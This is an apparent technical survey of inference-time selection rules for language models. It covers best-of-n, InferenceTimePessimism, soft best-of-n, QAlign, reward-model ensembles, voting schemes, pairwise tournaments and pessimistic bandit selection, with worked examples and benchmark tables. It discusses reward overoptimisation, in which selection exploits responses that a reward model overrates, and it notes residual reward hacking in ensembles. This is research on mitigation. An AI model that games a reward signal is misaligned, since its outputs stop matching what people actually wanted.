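q(y | x) = p(y | x) × max(0, (s(x, y) − λ) / β)

The threshold λ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy never gives a response that scores below λ. Above λ, the factor multiplying p(y | x) rises linearly with the score. A larger β means more caution here, but less caution in the exponential formula for the KL-optimal policy.

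### InferenceTimePessimism step by step

A system can't compute this policy directly, because it can't list every response. Huang and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. For scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages exactly one over the N responses.
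3. Compute M = (1 − λ)/β, the largest factor that any response could receive.
4. Draw new responses one at a time, up to N of them. Accept each with probability max(0, (score − λ)/β) / M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If all N fail, return one further draw from the reference model, whatever its score.

Step 2 needs only a sorted list of scores. The algorithm first sets λ to the average score minus β. If λ is not below every score, the algorithm drops the lowest score and resets λ to the average of the k remaining scores minus β × N/k. It repeats this until λ is below all the remaining scores.

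Step 4 is rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. The reference model produces each response with probability p(y | x), and the algorithm accepts it with probability proportional to its factor, so accepted responses are distributed in proportion to p(y | x) times that factor.

The four responses from the earlier example have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.525. With β set to 0.3, the first attempt at λ is 0.525 − 0.3 = 0.225. This is above A's score of 0.2, so the algorithm drops A. The other three scores average 0.633, and subtracting 0.3 × 4/3 gives a λ of 0.233, which is below all three.

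The factors for B, C and D are 0.56, 1.22 and 2.22. Dividing by four, because the reference model produces each response a quarter of the time, gives the probabilities in the middle column:

| Response | Score | True reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.3 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
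| Expected true reward | | | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

In step 4, the algorithm accepts B 22% of the time, C 48% and D 87%, and needs 2.6 draws on average. With β at 0.05, λ rises to 0.7 and only D remains, so the rule returns the same response as best-of-n. With β at 3, the rule behaves almost like the reference model.

Caution helps in this example because the reward model overrates D. If the scores were correct, the rule with β = 0.3 would achieve an average quality of 0.74, while best-of-n would achieve 0.9.

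### Why the guarantee does not weaken with more samples

Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so its exposure to rare errors grows with n. InferenceTimePessimism aims for a policy that makes no response more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, however large N is. With β at 0.3, the limit is 4.3. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, the target policy returns such a response at most 4.3 times in 10,000, while best-of-n with 10,000 samples returns one 63% of the time. For InferenceTimePessimism, extra samples only improve the estimate of λ and make the algorithm less likely to reach step 5.

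Once N is large enough, the bound on regret no longer contains N. Leaving out constant factors, it is

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C × ε, which matches, up to a constant factor, the lower limit for any method. Huang and colleagues call the rule "scaling-monotonic". They note that its performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the level that the bound guarantees, but it never falls below that level.

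The guarantee requires roughly √C/ε samples, or about 100 when ε is 0.01 and C is close to 1, while best-of-n needs about 22 for its weaker guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the lower limit, so a more efficient algorithm would still need most of these samples.

The right β also depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. Unlike best-of-n, the rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores: multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because λ and the maximum possible score shift by the same amount.

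### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, the primary school problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues; 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset; and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used four reward models, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, and several small open language models as reference models. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192 to simulate each rule.

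The table shows results on GSM8K with 8,192 samples. Each figure is the change in accuracy relative to the reference model's, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as +10%.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, cautious rule | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
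| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n made both language models less accurate than they were without selection, and the cautious rule prevented this. The contrast was larger for Mistral-7B on MATH, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 20% and the cautious rule raised it by 10%. With better reward models, the difference between the two rules was usually within the margin of error. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM, where best-of-n improved accuracy by 64% and the cautious rule improved it by 53%.

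The comparison also gave the cautious rule an advantage. Huang and colleagues report its results for the best value of β, but fixed n at 8,192, far more samples than most systems would draw. The table therefore shows that the cautious rule protects a system that samples too much from a weak reward model. It does not show that the rule outperforms best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and Huang and colleagues found that the two perform similarly in that case.

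They explain this with their own theory. All three tasks have right and wrong answers, so average and worst-case coverage are the same for a policy that gives only correct answers, and best-of-n should be nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference under finer measures of quality, such as whether every step of a proof is correct, but leave that test to future work. The experiments therefore support their claim that best-of-n gets worse with too many samples, but provide much less support for their claim that it cannot match the cautious rule even with the right number of samples.

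### Softening the choice

A simpler way to be cautious is to keep the n samples and choose among them at random, with better odds for higher scores. In soft best-of-n, the probability of returning response i is

exp(sᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(sⱼ/τ) over all n responses)

The temperature τ works as it does when a language model samples tokens. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n, and as τ grows, it approaches a random draw from the reference model. If the samples are A, B, C and D and τ is 0.3, the rule picks them with probabilities 0.06, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.60. Aminian and colleagues point out an equivalent procedure, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by τ, to each score and returns the response with the highest total.

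As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the KL-optimal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential function of the score. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from that policy is at most

sinh²(1/(2τ)) / n

With τ at 0.3, the bound is 0.41 nats for 16 samples. With τ at 0.1, bringing the bound down to 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 samples. The 1/n rate provably cannot be improved in general. In an example with three possible responses, best-of-n scored clearly lower on average than the best possible for its KL divergence until n reached about 50. Soft best-of-n stayed close to the best possible for every n, as long as τ was not too small.

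This theorem describes the reward model's score, so it does not show whether the responses are better. Aminian and colleagues address that question by bounding regret in true reward, after converting both scores and true rewards to quantiles. Their measure of reward model error is close to the average squared error at high temperatures and approaches the largest squared error on any response at low temperatures. Their bound for best-of-n contains the largest error, while their bound for soft best-of-n contains a smaller error term plus a penalty for not always choosing the top-scoring response. Best-of-n has the better bound if the reward model makes no errors, but soft best-of-n at an intermediate temperature can have a better one if the errors are serious.

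This explains how softening could help but doesn't prove that it does, because both bounds are very loose. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the reward model misjudges 5% of responses and the system draws 256 samples. The paper's formulas then give a regret bound of about 9.3 for best-of-n and 5.2 for soft best-of-n at its best temperature. True reward lies between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1 under either rule.

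Aminian and colleagues' experiment is more informative. They used a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model, to answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and had GPT-4o rate how harmless the responses were. Best-of-n worked well with ArmoRM as the reward model. With a weaker reward model, best-of-n produced more harmful responses at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this effect. The effect was small, since the ratings with the weaker model stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. InferenceTimePessimism performed about as well as soft best-of-n, but Aminian and colleagues prefer soft best-of-n because it is easier to implement and tune.

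Huang and colleagues object to aiming for the KL-optimal policy for two reasons. For some problems, it cannot achieve the best possible regret at any temperature, because KL divergence does not adequately penalise rare, overrated responses. Sampling from it can also take many draws. For scores between 0 and 1, rejection sampling may require around exp(1/τ) draws, which is about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. InferenceTimePessimism requires a number of draws proportional to 1/β, or roughly 10 when β is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

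### Revising one response repeatedly

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approach the KL-optimal policy without drawing every response from scratch. Their method, QAlign, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques that produce samples from a distribution by making a long series of random changes. It starts with one response from the reference model and repeats three steps:

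1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Keep the text before that position and have the reference model write a new ending.
3. Replace the current response with the new one, with probability min(1, exp((new score − old score)/τ) × old length/new length).

When the two responses are equally long, QAlign always accepts the new one if it scores higher. With τ at 0.3, a new response that scores 0.6 still has a 37% chance of replacing one that scores 0.9, so the chain can leave a response that the reward model overrates. The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the formula, so QAlign only needs to be able to generate text from a given beginning. However, successive responses share their opening text, which makes the chain slower to explore very different answers.

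For a fixed τ, more steps bring the samples closer to a fixed target, whereas the target of best-of-n changes as n grows. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n resembles the KL-optimal policy at a temperature that falls with n, so drawing more samples also makes it less cautious. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a temperature of about 0.62σ with 16 samples and 0.32σ with 1,000.

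QAlign chooses a response from the chain by its agreement with the others rather than by its score. For questions with a definite answer, it returns the most common answer. For open-ended requests, it picks the response whose wording overlaps most with the others.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign with Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and a general-purpose reward model. With 1,024 responses per question, average accuracy across five benchmarks was 67.1% for QAlign and 53.5% for best-of-n. Much of this difference comes from voting. A majority vote among ordinary samples, with no reward model, scored 62.3%. A vote weighted by exp(s/τ), which targets the same distribution as QAlign but uses independent samples, scored 59.2%. QAlign's chain of samples therefore seems to improve on independent sampling, but the gap between QAlign and best-of-n overstates the benefit of caution about scores.

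Best-of-n did better with a reward model trained specifically for mathematics. As computation increased, its error rate on GSM8K was temporarily lower than QAlign's but then began to rise, while QAlign's kept falling.

### Using disagreement among several reward models

All of these rules treat two responses with the same score alike, even if only one deserves it. An ensemble of reward models can sometimes distinguish them. Reward models trained from different random starting points should agree about familiar kinds of response and disagree where the data gives little guidance. A selection rule can then penalise only the responses on which they disagree.

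*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) defines three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models all give response C a score of 0.6, while four of them give response D 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0.5. D wins on the mean, 0.9 to 0.6, but C wins on the lowest score, 0.6 to 0.5. The sample variance of D's scores is 0.05, so C wins under the third rule only if the multiple is greater than 6.

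Coste and colleagues point out that one reward model's large overestimate can still raise the mean score, so using the mean is not cautious. Using the lowest score is safe as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the response, but it can also cause the system to reject a good response that a single model underrates.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower scores but pays a price, b, for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The worst the adversary can do is reduce the combined score to

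−b × log(average of exp(−rᵢ/b))

where rᵢ is the score from reward model i. When b is very large, the adversary can hardly change the weights, and the result is the mean. As b approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2b.

The third rule can go wrong when the scores are not normally distributed. In the example, with b at 0.05, the full formula gives D a combined score of 0.58, but the variance rule gives it 0.4, which is lower than any of the five reward models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to single low scores. But even the variance is hard to estimate from so few models; for an ensemble of five, the typical relative error is 71%. Their paper explains what each rule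 assumes, but it contains no experiments to show which one selects the best responses.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence on how well ensembles work. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation compared with single reward models, both in training language models and in choosing among finished responses. They worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, than when they differed only in the later fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking remained, because every reward model in the ensemble made similar errors.

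A larger ensemble does not solve this problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging removes errors that are independent across reward models. If the models share a bias, the ensemble converges on the policy that is best according to the biased average. Low disagreement among the models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, especially when they all learned from the same comparisons.

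Pretraining each reward model separately also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes a design that needs less, in which the reward models share one language model and differ only in the final linear layer. The combined score is the lowest of their scores. However, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models that share most of their parameters are likely to share more of their errors.

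### Training the reward model to be cautious

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that penalties on distance from the reference model can be too cautious, because they count against good responses that happen to be unusual. They leave best-of-n unchanged and make the reward model itself pessimistic. After ordinary training, they fine-tune it to minimise

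(average score of best-of-n's responses − average score of a reference policy's responses) + β × loss on the human comparisons

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that best-of-n currently returns. The second part keeps the scores consistent with people's recorded choices, which limits how far the first part can lower them. Because best-of-n already returns the highest-scoring sample, the method does not need to train a second model to search for overrated responses. At each step, it samples again, finds the new top-scoring responses and updates the reward model.

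On the Reddit summarisation task, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The selection rule did not change, but the improvement required access to the preference data and further training of the reward model. A developer using someone else's finished reward model may not be able to meet these requirements.

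## The case for weighing agreement among the responses

Best-of-n and most of the cautious rules consider each response's score separately. A set of samples also shows which answers the reference model reaches repeatedly. Some researchers treat this agreement as evidence that an answer is correct, because a question usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Counting agreement also reduces the influence of a single response that the reward model overrates.

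### Voting on final answers

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several worked solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. It does not use a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early result in which a vote among 40 solutions raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google language model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

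Voting can work even when most responses are wrong, since the correct answer only has to be more common than any other. If the reference model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among many samples is almost always right. But if it still gives the correct answer 30% of the time and gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make the vote less accurate. A vote among 100 samples picks the correct answer only about 11% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never does.

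*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proposes cutting each solution off partway, having the language model write a new ending, and giving more weight to answers that recur. When there are only two possible answers, this can recover a correct answer that only a minority of the solutions reached, provided that correct answers recur more often than wrong ones.

### Weighting the votes by score

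Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose that eight responses to a mathematics question give three different answers, and that 12 is correct:

| Answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

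Best-of-n returns 20 and majority voting returns 15, but the weighted vote returns 12.

The weighted vote fails when the reference model strongly favours a wrong answer. If seven of the eight responses had answered 15 with a score of 0.4 each, and one had answered 12 with a score of 0.9, 15 would have won the vote by 2.8 to 0.9. Best-of-n would have returned 12, the correct answer.

Raw totals also depend on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Adding 5 to every score in the table would change the totals to 17.2, 21.2 and 5.9, so the answer 15 would win. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the samples' average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. It then weights each response by its probability under soft best-of-n and adds up the weights for each answer.

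This rule becomes best-of-n as the temperature τ approaches zero and majority voting as τ grows. For the responses in the table, it returns 20 when τ is below about 0.6, 15 when τ is above about 6, and the correct answer in between.

Singh and Chowdhury tested the rule on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 24 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. A single sample was correct 63.6% of the time.

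| Reward model | Best-of-n | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| ArmoRM | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Skywork V1 | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 76.8% | 78.8% |

The weighted vote did better than best-of-n with every reward model. With ArmoRM, its lead grew to eight points at 512 samples (77.8% against 69.8%). However, two voting methods that used no reward model scored 75.4% with at most 24 samples. Weighting by reward scores therefore improved on agreement alone only with the two Skywork models, and FsfairX's scores made the vote worse.

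*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares two selection rules using the same 256 solutions for each question and the same score, which is based on the language model's own confidence. Returning the most confident solution gave 73.85% accuracy, while a vote weighted by confidence rank gave 79.63%.

### How much weight a score deserves

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights from Bayes' rule. They assume that the language model gives the correct answer with probability q, that the other m − 1 answers are equally likely, and that responses are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The weight of a response is then

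log( P(score | correct) / P(score | wrong) ) + log( q × (m − 1) / (1 − q) )

The first term measures how strongly the score indicates that the response is correct, and the second measures how reliable the language model is. With three possible answers and a q of 0.4, the second term is 0.29. A score that is five times as common among correct responses as among wrong ones gives a weight of 1.90. A score that is five times as common among wrong responses gives −1.32, so a low-scoring response should count against its own answer. Assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely excludes the main cause of voting failures, which is a popular wrong answer.

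Kuang and colleagues approximate the weights with a simple curve and use up to 1,000 questions with known answers to choose the score at which the weight becomes negative. They tested this on the MATH dataset with 32 samples per problem from five language models, using process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. With one of the weaker reward models, average accuracy was 52.7% for best-of-n, 57.4% for an ordinary weighted vote and 57.6% for the calibrated vote. With the strongest, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, it was 65.3% for best-of-n, 63.5% for the ordinary weighted vote and 65.9% for the calibrated vote.

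A good enough reward model can make majority voting unnecessary. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) trained a scorer to predict how much a partial solution helps other models solve the problem. When they used it to choose among up to 128 solutions, picking the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) was usually at or near the top of their comparison. Majority voting often stopped improving on problems where correct answers were not dominant.

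### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-n is itself a random procedure, since a second run with fresh samples may return a different answer. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, examined 500 mathematics questions and found about 175 on which best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time. The correct answer is often still the most likely winner on such questions. Their method looks for that winner without generating more responses:

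1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and record the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat step 2 about 10,000 times and return the answer recorded most often.

The result can also be calculated directly. If the responses are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the response with rank j wins a round with probability (j/N)^m − ((j − 1)/N)^m. Majority of the Bests is therefore a vote weighted only by rank, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. For the eight responses in the table, with m = 2, the correct answer wins 52% of rounds, the answer 15 wins 25% and the answer 20 wins 23%.

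For the method to work, m must be well below N. If they are equal, the top-scoring response appears in at least 63% of rounds and wins every round it appears in, so the method returns the best-of-n answer. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to √N or chose it by checking how stable the estimated winning probabilities were, and the two approaches worked about equally well.

The table gives their accuracy on MATH500 with 128 samples, using the second approach:

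| Language model | Reward model | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRM | 56.7% | 60.7% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 55.0% | 52.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM | 60.6% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 68.5% |
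| Qwen2.5-3B | GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

Across five benchmarks, Majority of the Bests outperformed best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of task, language model and reward model. An ordinary weighted vote achieved about four-fifths of its average gain on MATH500 but was less dependable elsewhere. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the weighted vote with Qwen2.5-3B and GRM scored only 54.9%, compared with 77.7% for best-of-n and 77.4% for Majority of the Bests. Negative scores could cause this, because each extra response would then lower its answer's total.

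Majority of the Bests performs worse than best-of-n when the reference model is rarely right but the reward model is accurate. Best-of-n then selects the rare correct answer from all N responses, but most groups of m don't contain it.

### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses frequency as a filter. Its rule discards every answer that makes up less than a share α of the samples and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains, or the top k if the user can accept several. With α at 25%, the rule drops one of the table's three answers, 20, and returns 12. It would also drop the correct answer if only one response in eight gave it.

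The filter works because a reward model with a small root-mean-square error ε cannot be badly wrong about common answers. Its error on an answer with probability p is at most ε/√p.

Di and colleagues define regret as the gap between the best possible answer and the best of the k submitted. They assume a single best answer, so coverage C is one divided by that answer's probability. With α set to 3/(4C) and enough samples, regret is at most, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

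ε* + √(C × ε² / k)

where ε* is the reward model's error on the best answer itself. Submitting four answers instead of one halves the second term. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, and unlike the regret of best-of-n, it does not grow with the number of samples. By contrast, majority voting can have high regret however many samples it uses, even if a perfect reward model weights the votes.

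However, choosing α to get this guarantee requires knowing C, and the proof requires at least 16 × C × log(k × C/ε²) samples. That is about 10,500 samples when the best answer has probability 1/50, ε is 0.01 and the system submits one answer.

Experiments with Best-of-Majority show a smaller benefit than the theory might suggest. On MATH500, with 500 samples from Qwen3-4B and AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model, best-of-n scored 83.6% and majority voting 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α. When the system could submit ten answers, all three methods scored about 90%.

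### Comparing responses two at a time

A judge that reads two responses together may notice a difference that separate scores miss. The cost depends on how many pairs it reads:

| Scheme | Comparisons | n = 8 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each response with the best so far | n − 1 | 7 | 127 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 7 | 127 |
| Six matches for each response | 3n | 24 | 384 |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 8,128 |

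*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the first scheme, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers either a knockout or ratings based on all pairs. Judges often favour whichever response comes first or last, so some systems present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

If the judge always prefers a good response to a bad one, comparing all pairs and choosing the response with the most wins will find a good response when there is one, because each good response beats every bad one and bad responses can beat only each other. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a system can learn such a judge from labelled responses. It proves that, when rewards only mark responses as right or wrong, this is possible exactly when there is a limit to how many pairs of responses the candidate reward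 functions can order in every possible way.

Judges make mistakes, and in a knockout tournament a single mistake can eliminate a correct response. In the tournaments in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), the judges preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one of eight solutions is correct, it must win three matches in a row to be selected, which would happen 48% to 79% of the time if the errors were independent.

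Guan and Du run a tournament among the solutions and decide each match by a vote among five prompted judges, each of which considers one aspect, such as logical soundness. Choosing among eight solutions takes 70 calls. GPT-5.2 wrote solutions to 150 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The tournament scored 82.7%, compared with 68.0% for best-of-n with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

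Comparing pairs accounted for less than half of that gain. The tournament used GPT-5-mini as its judge, and when the same five judges approved or rejected each solution separately, accuracy was already 78.0%. A knockout in which the judge answered a general question about which solution was better, five times per match, scored only 69.3%. When Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the solutions, this version scored 95.3%, below the 97.3% of best-of-n.

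*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives stronger evidence against pairwise selection. A grader that scored each proof separately, with detailed context, outperformed both a knockout tournament and a comparison of all pairs at every number of candidates tested.

Pairwise judgements can also supplement a vote. *Compare to Correct* (2026) uses them to adjust voting weights, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by an average of 4.6 percentage points across six voting rules.

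When comparisons are limited, a bandit rule can choose which pairs to judge. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier comparisons to estimate each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a plausible quality for each response and compares those that come out highest, so it makes few comparisons between clearly poor responses. The method reached 94% on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, 20 points above the best alternative. But it also writes new responses based on the best ones so far, so the result does not isolate the effect of selection.

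### Responses that share no final answer

No two essays give the same answer in the way that two solutions to an equation can. If every response counts as a separate answer, majority voting chooses at random. Majority of the Bests and the vote proposed by Singh and Chowdhury both return the top-scoring response, as best-of-n does. Best-of-Majority either keeps every response or discards them all.

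Code is an intermediate case, because programs with different text can behave the same way. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) groups programs by behaviour and has a language model compare representatives of randomly paired groups.

For ordinary text, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, replace exact agreement with similarity. Their rule returns the response with the highest value of

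s(x, y) + β × (average of U(y, y′) over the n samples y′)

where U measures how similar two responses are. They calculate it from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. With β at zero, the rule is best-of-n, and with a very large β, it returns the most typical response. Suppose that response D scores 0.9 and has an average similarity of 0.4 to the samples, while C scores 0.6 and has an average similarity of 0.8. The rule then prefers C whenever β is above 0.75.

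The similarity term acts as a penalty on the Wasserstein distance from the reference model. This distance is the lowest total cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into another. A policy that always returns y puts all its probability on y, so each sample's share of 1/n must move to y. If moving from y′ to y costs −U(y, y′), the total cost is minus the average similarity. Adding β times the similarity is therefore the same as subtracting β times the distance. Two responses that differ by one contraction are nearly the same under this distance, whereas KL divergence would count them as entirely different.

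Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule on general instructions and on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 samples from two small language models. It outperformed best-of-n in most settings. The three reward models were weak. Their rank correlations with Eurus, the stronger reward model used as the judge, were only 0.32 to 0.40. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the task. About ten prompts were enough to find a good value, but the search relied on Eurus's scores, which a developer with only a weak reward model would not have.

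Similarity also favours typical responses, so the rule can reject an unusual essay that is better than the rest. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) also assumes that good responses lie near the middle, because it ranks them by their distance from a weighted centre of the embeddings. Pairwise judges do not need this assumption or a shared answer, but Guan and Du tested theirs on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chess, not on long-form writing.

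## The case for treating selection as a contextual bandit problem

A reward model's score does not show how much evidence supports it. Two responses can both score 0.9, one because people preferred many responses like it and the other because of a single comparison. Some researchers argue that a selection rule should account for this difference, as a bandit algorithm would. If the developer has only a fixed log of comparisons, the rule can discount responses unlike those in the log. The system can also request the comparisons it lacks if people are available to make them.

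### Estimating a reward from logged comparisons

Zhu and colleagues study the fixed log. They assume that the true reward is linear:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

The vector φ(x, y) contains d known features of the prompt and response, such as the final internal state of a language model, and θ contains d unknown weights. This is the usual design of a reward model, simplified so that the developer trains only the final linear layer.

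Each comparison in the log gives a difference vector z, the features of the first response minus those of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the first response depends only on θ · z. The maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the weight vector that makes the recorded choices most probable, and ordinary reward model training has the same objective.

The log also shows how far θ̂ could be from the truth. Let Σ be the average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons, a matrix that records the directions in which the responses differed. Leaving out a small correction term, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ satisfies

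(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ w², where w = c × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form the confidence region, an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions that many comparisons cover and long in directions that few cover. If each comparison isolates one feature, a feature with 1% of the comparisons is about ten times as uncertain as a feature with the other 99%. The factor c grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. When one response is much better than another, people almost always choose it, so repeating the comparison reveals little about the size of the gap.

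### How one lucky win misleads the greedy rule

The greedy rule returns the response with the highest estimated reward, θ̂ · φ(x, y). The pessimistic rule finds the lowest reward that any θ in the confidence region gives each response, and returns the response for which this lowest reward is highest. For a single prompt, the lowest reward is

θ̂ · f − w × √(fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f), where f = φ(x, y) − v

Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so the formula measures each response against a fixed reference point v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the log as v. The formula's first term is the ordinary estimate, and the second is a penalty that grows when few comparisons are relevant to the response.

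Their proof that the greedy rule can fail uses four responses, here called E, F, G and H, and two features that matter. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. The log contains one comparison of F with G, and all the others compare E with F. G is better than F by a full point, but F still wins a single comparison 27% of the time. If it does, that win is the only evidence about the first weight, and maximum likelihood raises the weight to the largest value allowed, which is about 1.36 in this example. With a large log, the estimates are then roughly as follows:

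| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate after F's win | Lowest reward in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −0.9 or less |
| F | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.0 or less |
| G | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | slightly below 0.1 |

The greedy rule returns E, which is one point worse than H. More comparisons of E with F do not help, because they provide no information about the first weight. The greedy rule's expected regret is therefore at least 0.1 for every log of more than one comparison.

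The pessimistic rule avoids this mistake. As long as the confidence region contains the true weights, a response's lowest reward cannot exceed its true reward, so neither E nor F can look better than G. H never appears in the log, but its reward depends only on the second weight, which the comparisons of E with F measure accurately. The rule's regret falls in proportion to 1/√n.

InferenceTimePessimism does not use the log, so it cannot discount individual responses that lack evidence and has to limit departures from the reference model instead.

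### What pessimism guarantees

For any log, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most, up to a constant factor,

w × √(gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g)

where g is the average features of the comparison policy's responses, minus v. The square root measures how well the log covers the comparison policy. The log does not have to cover bad responses, because the rule will avoid any response about which it has too little evidence. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when this coverage term is bounded, no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

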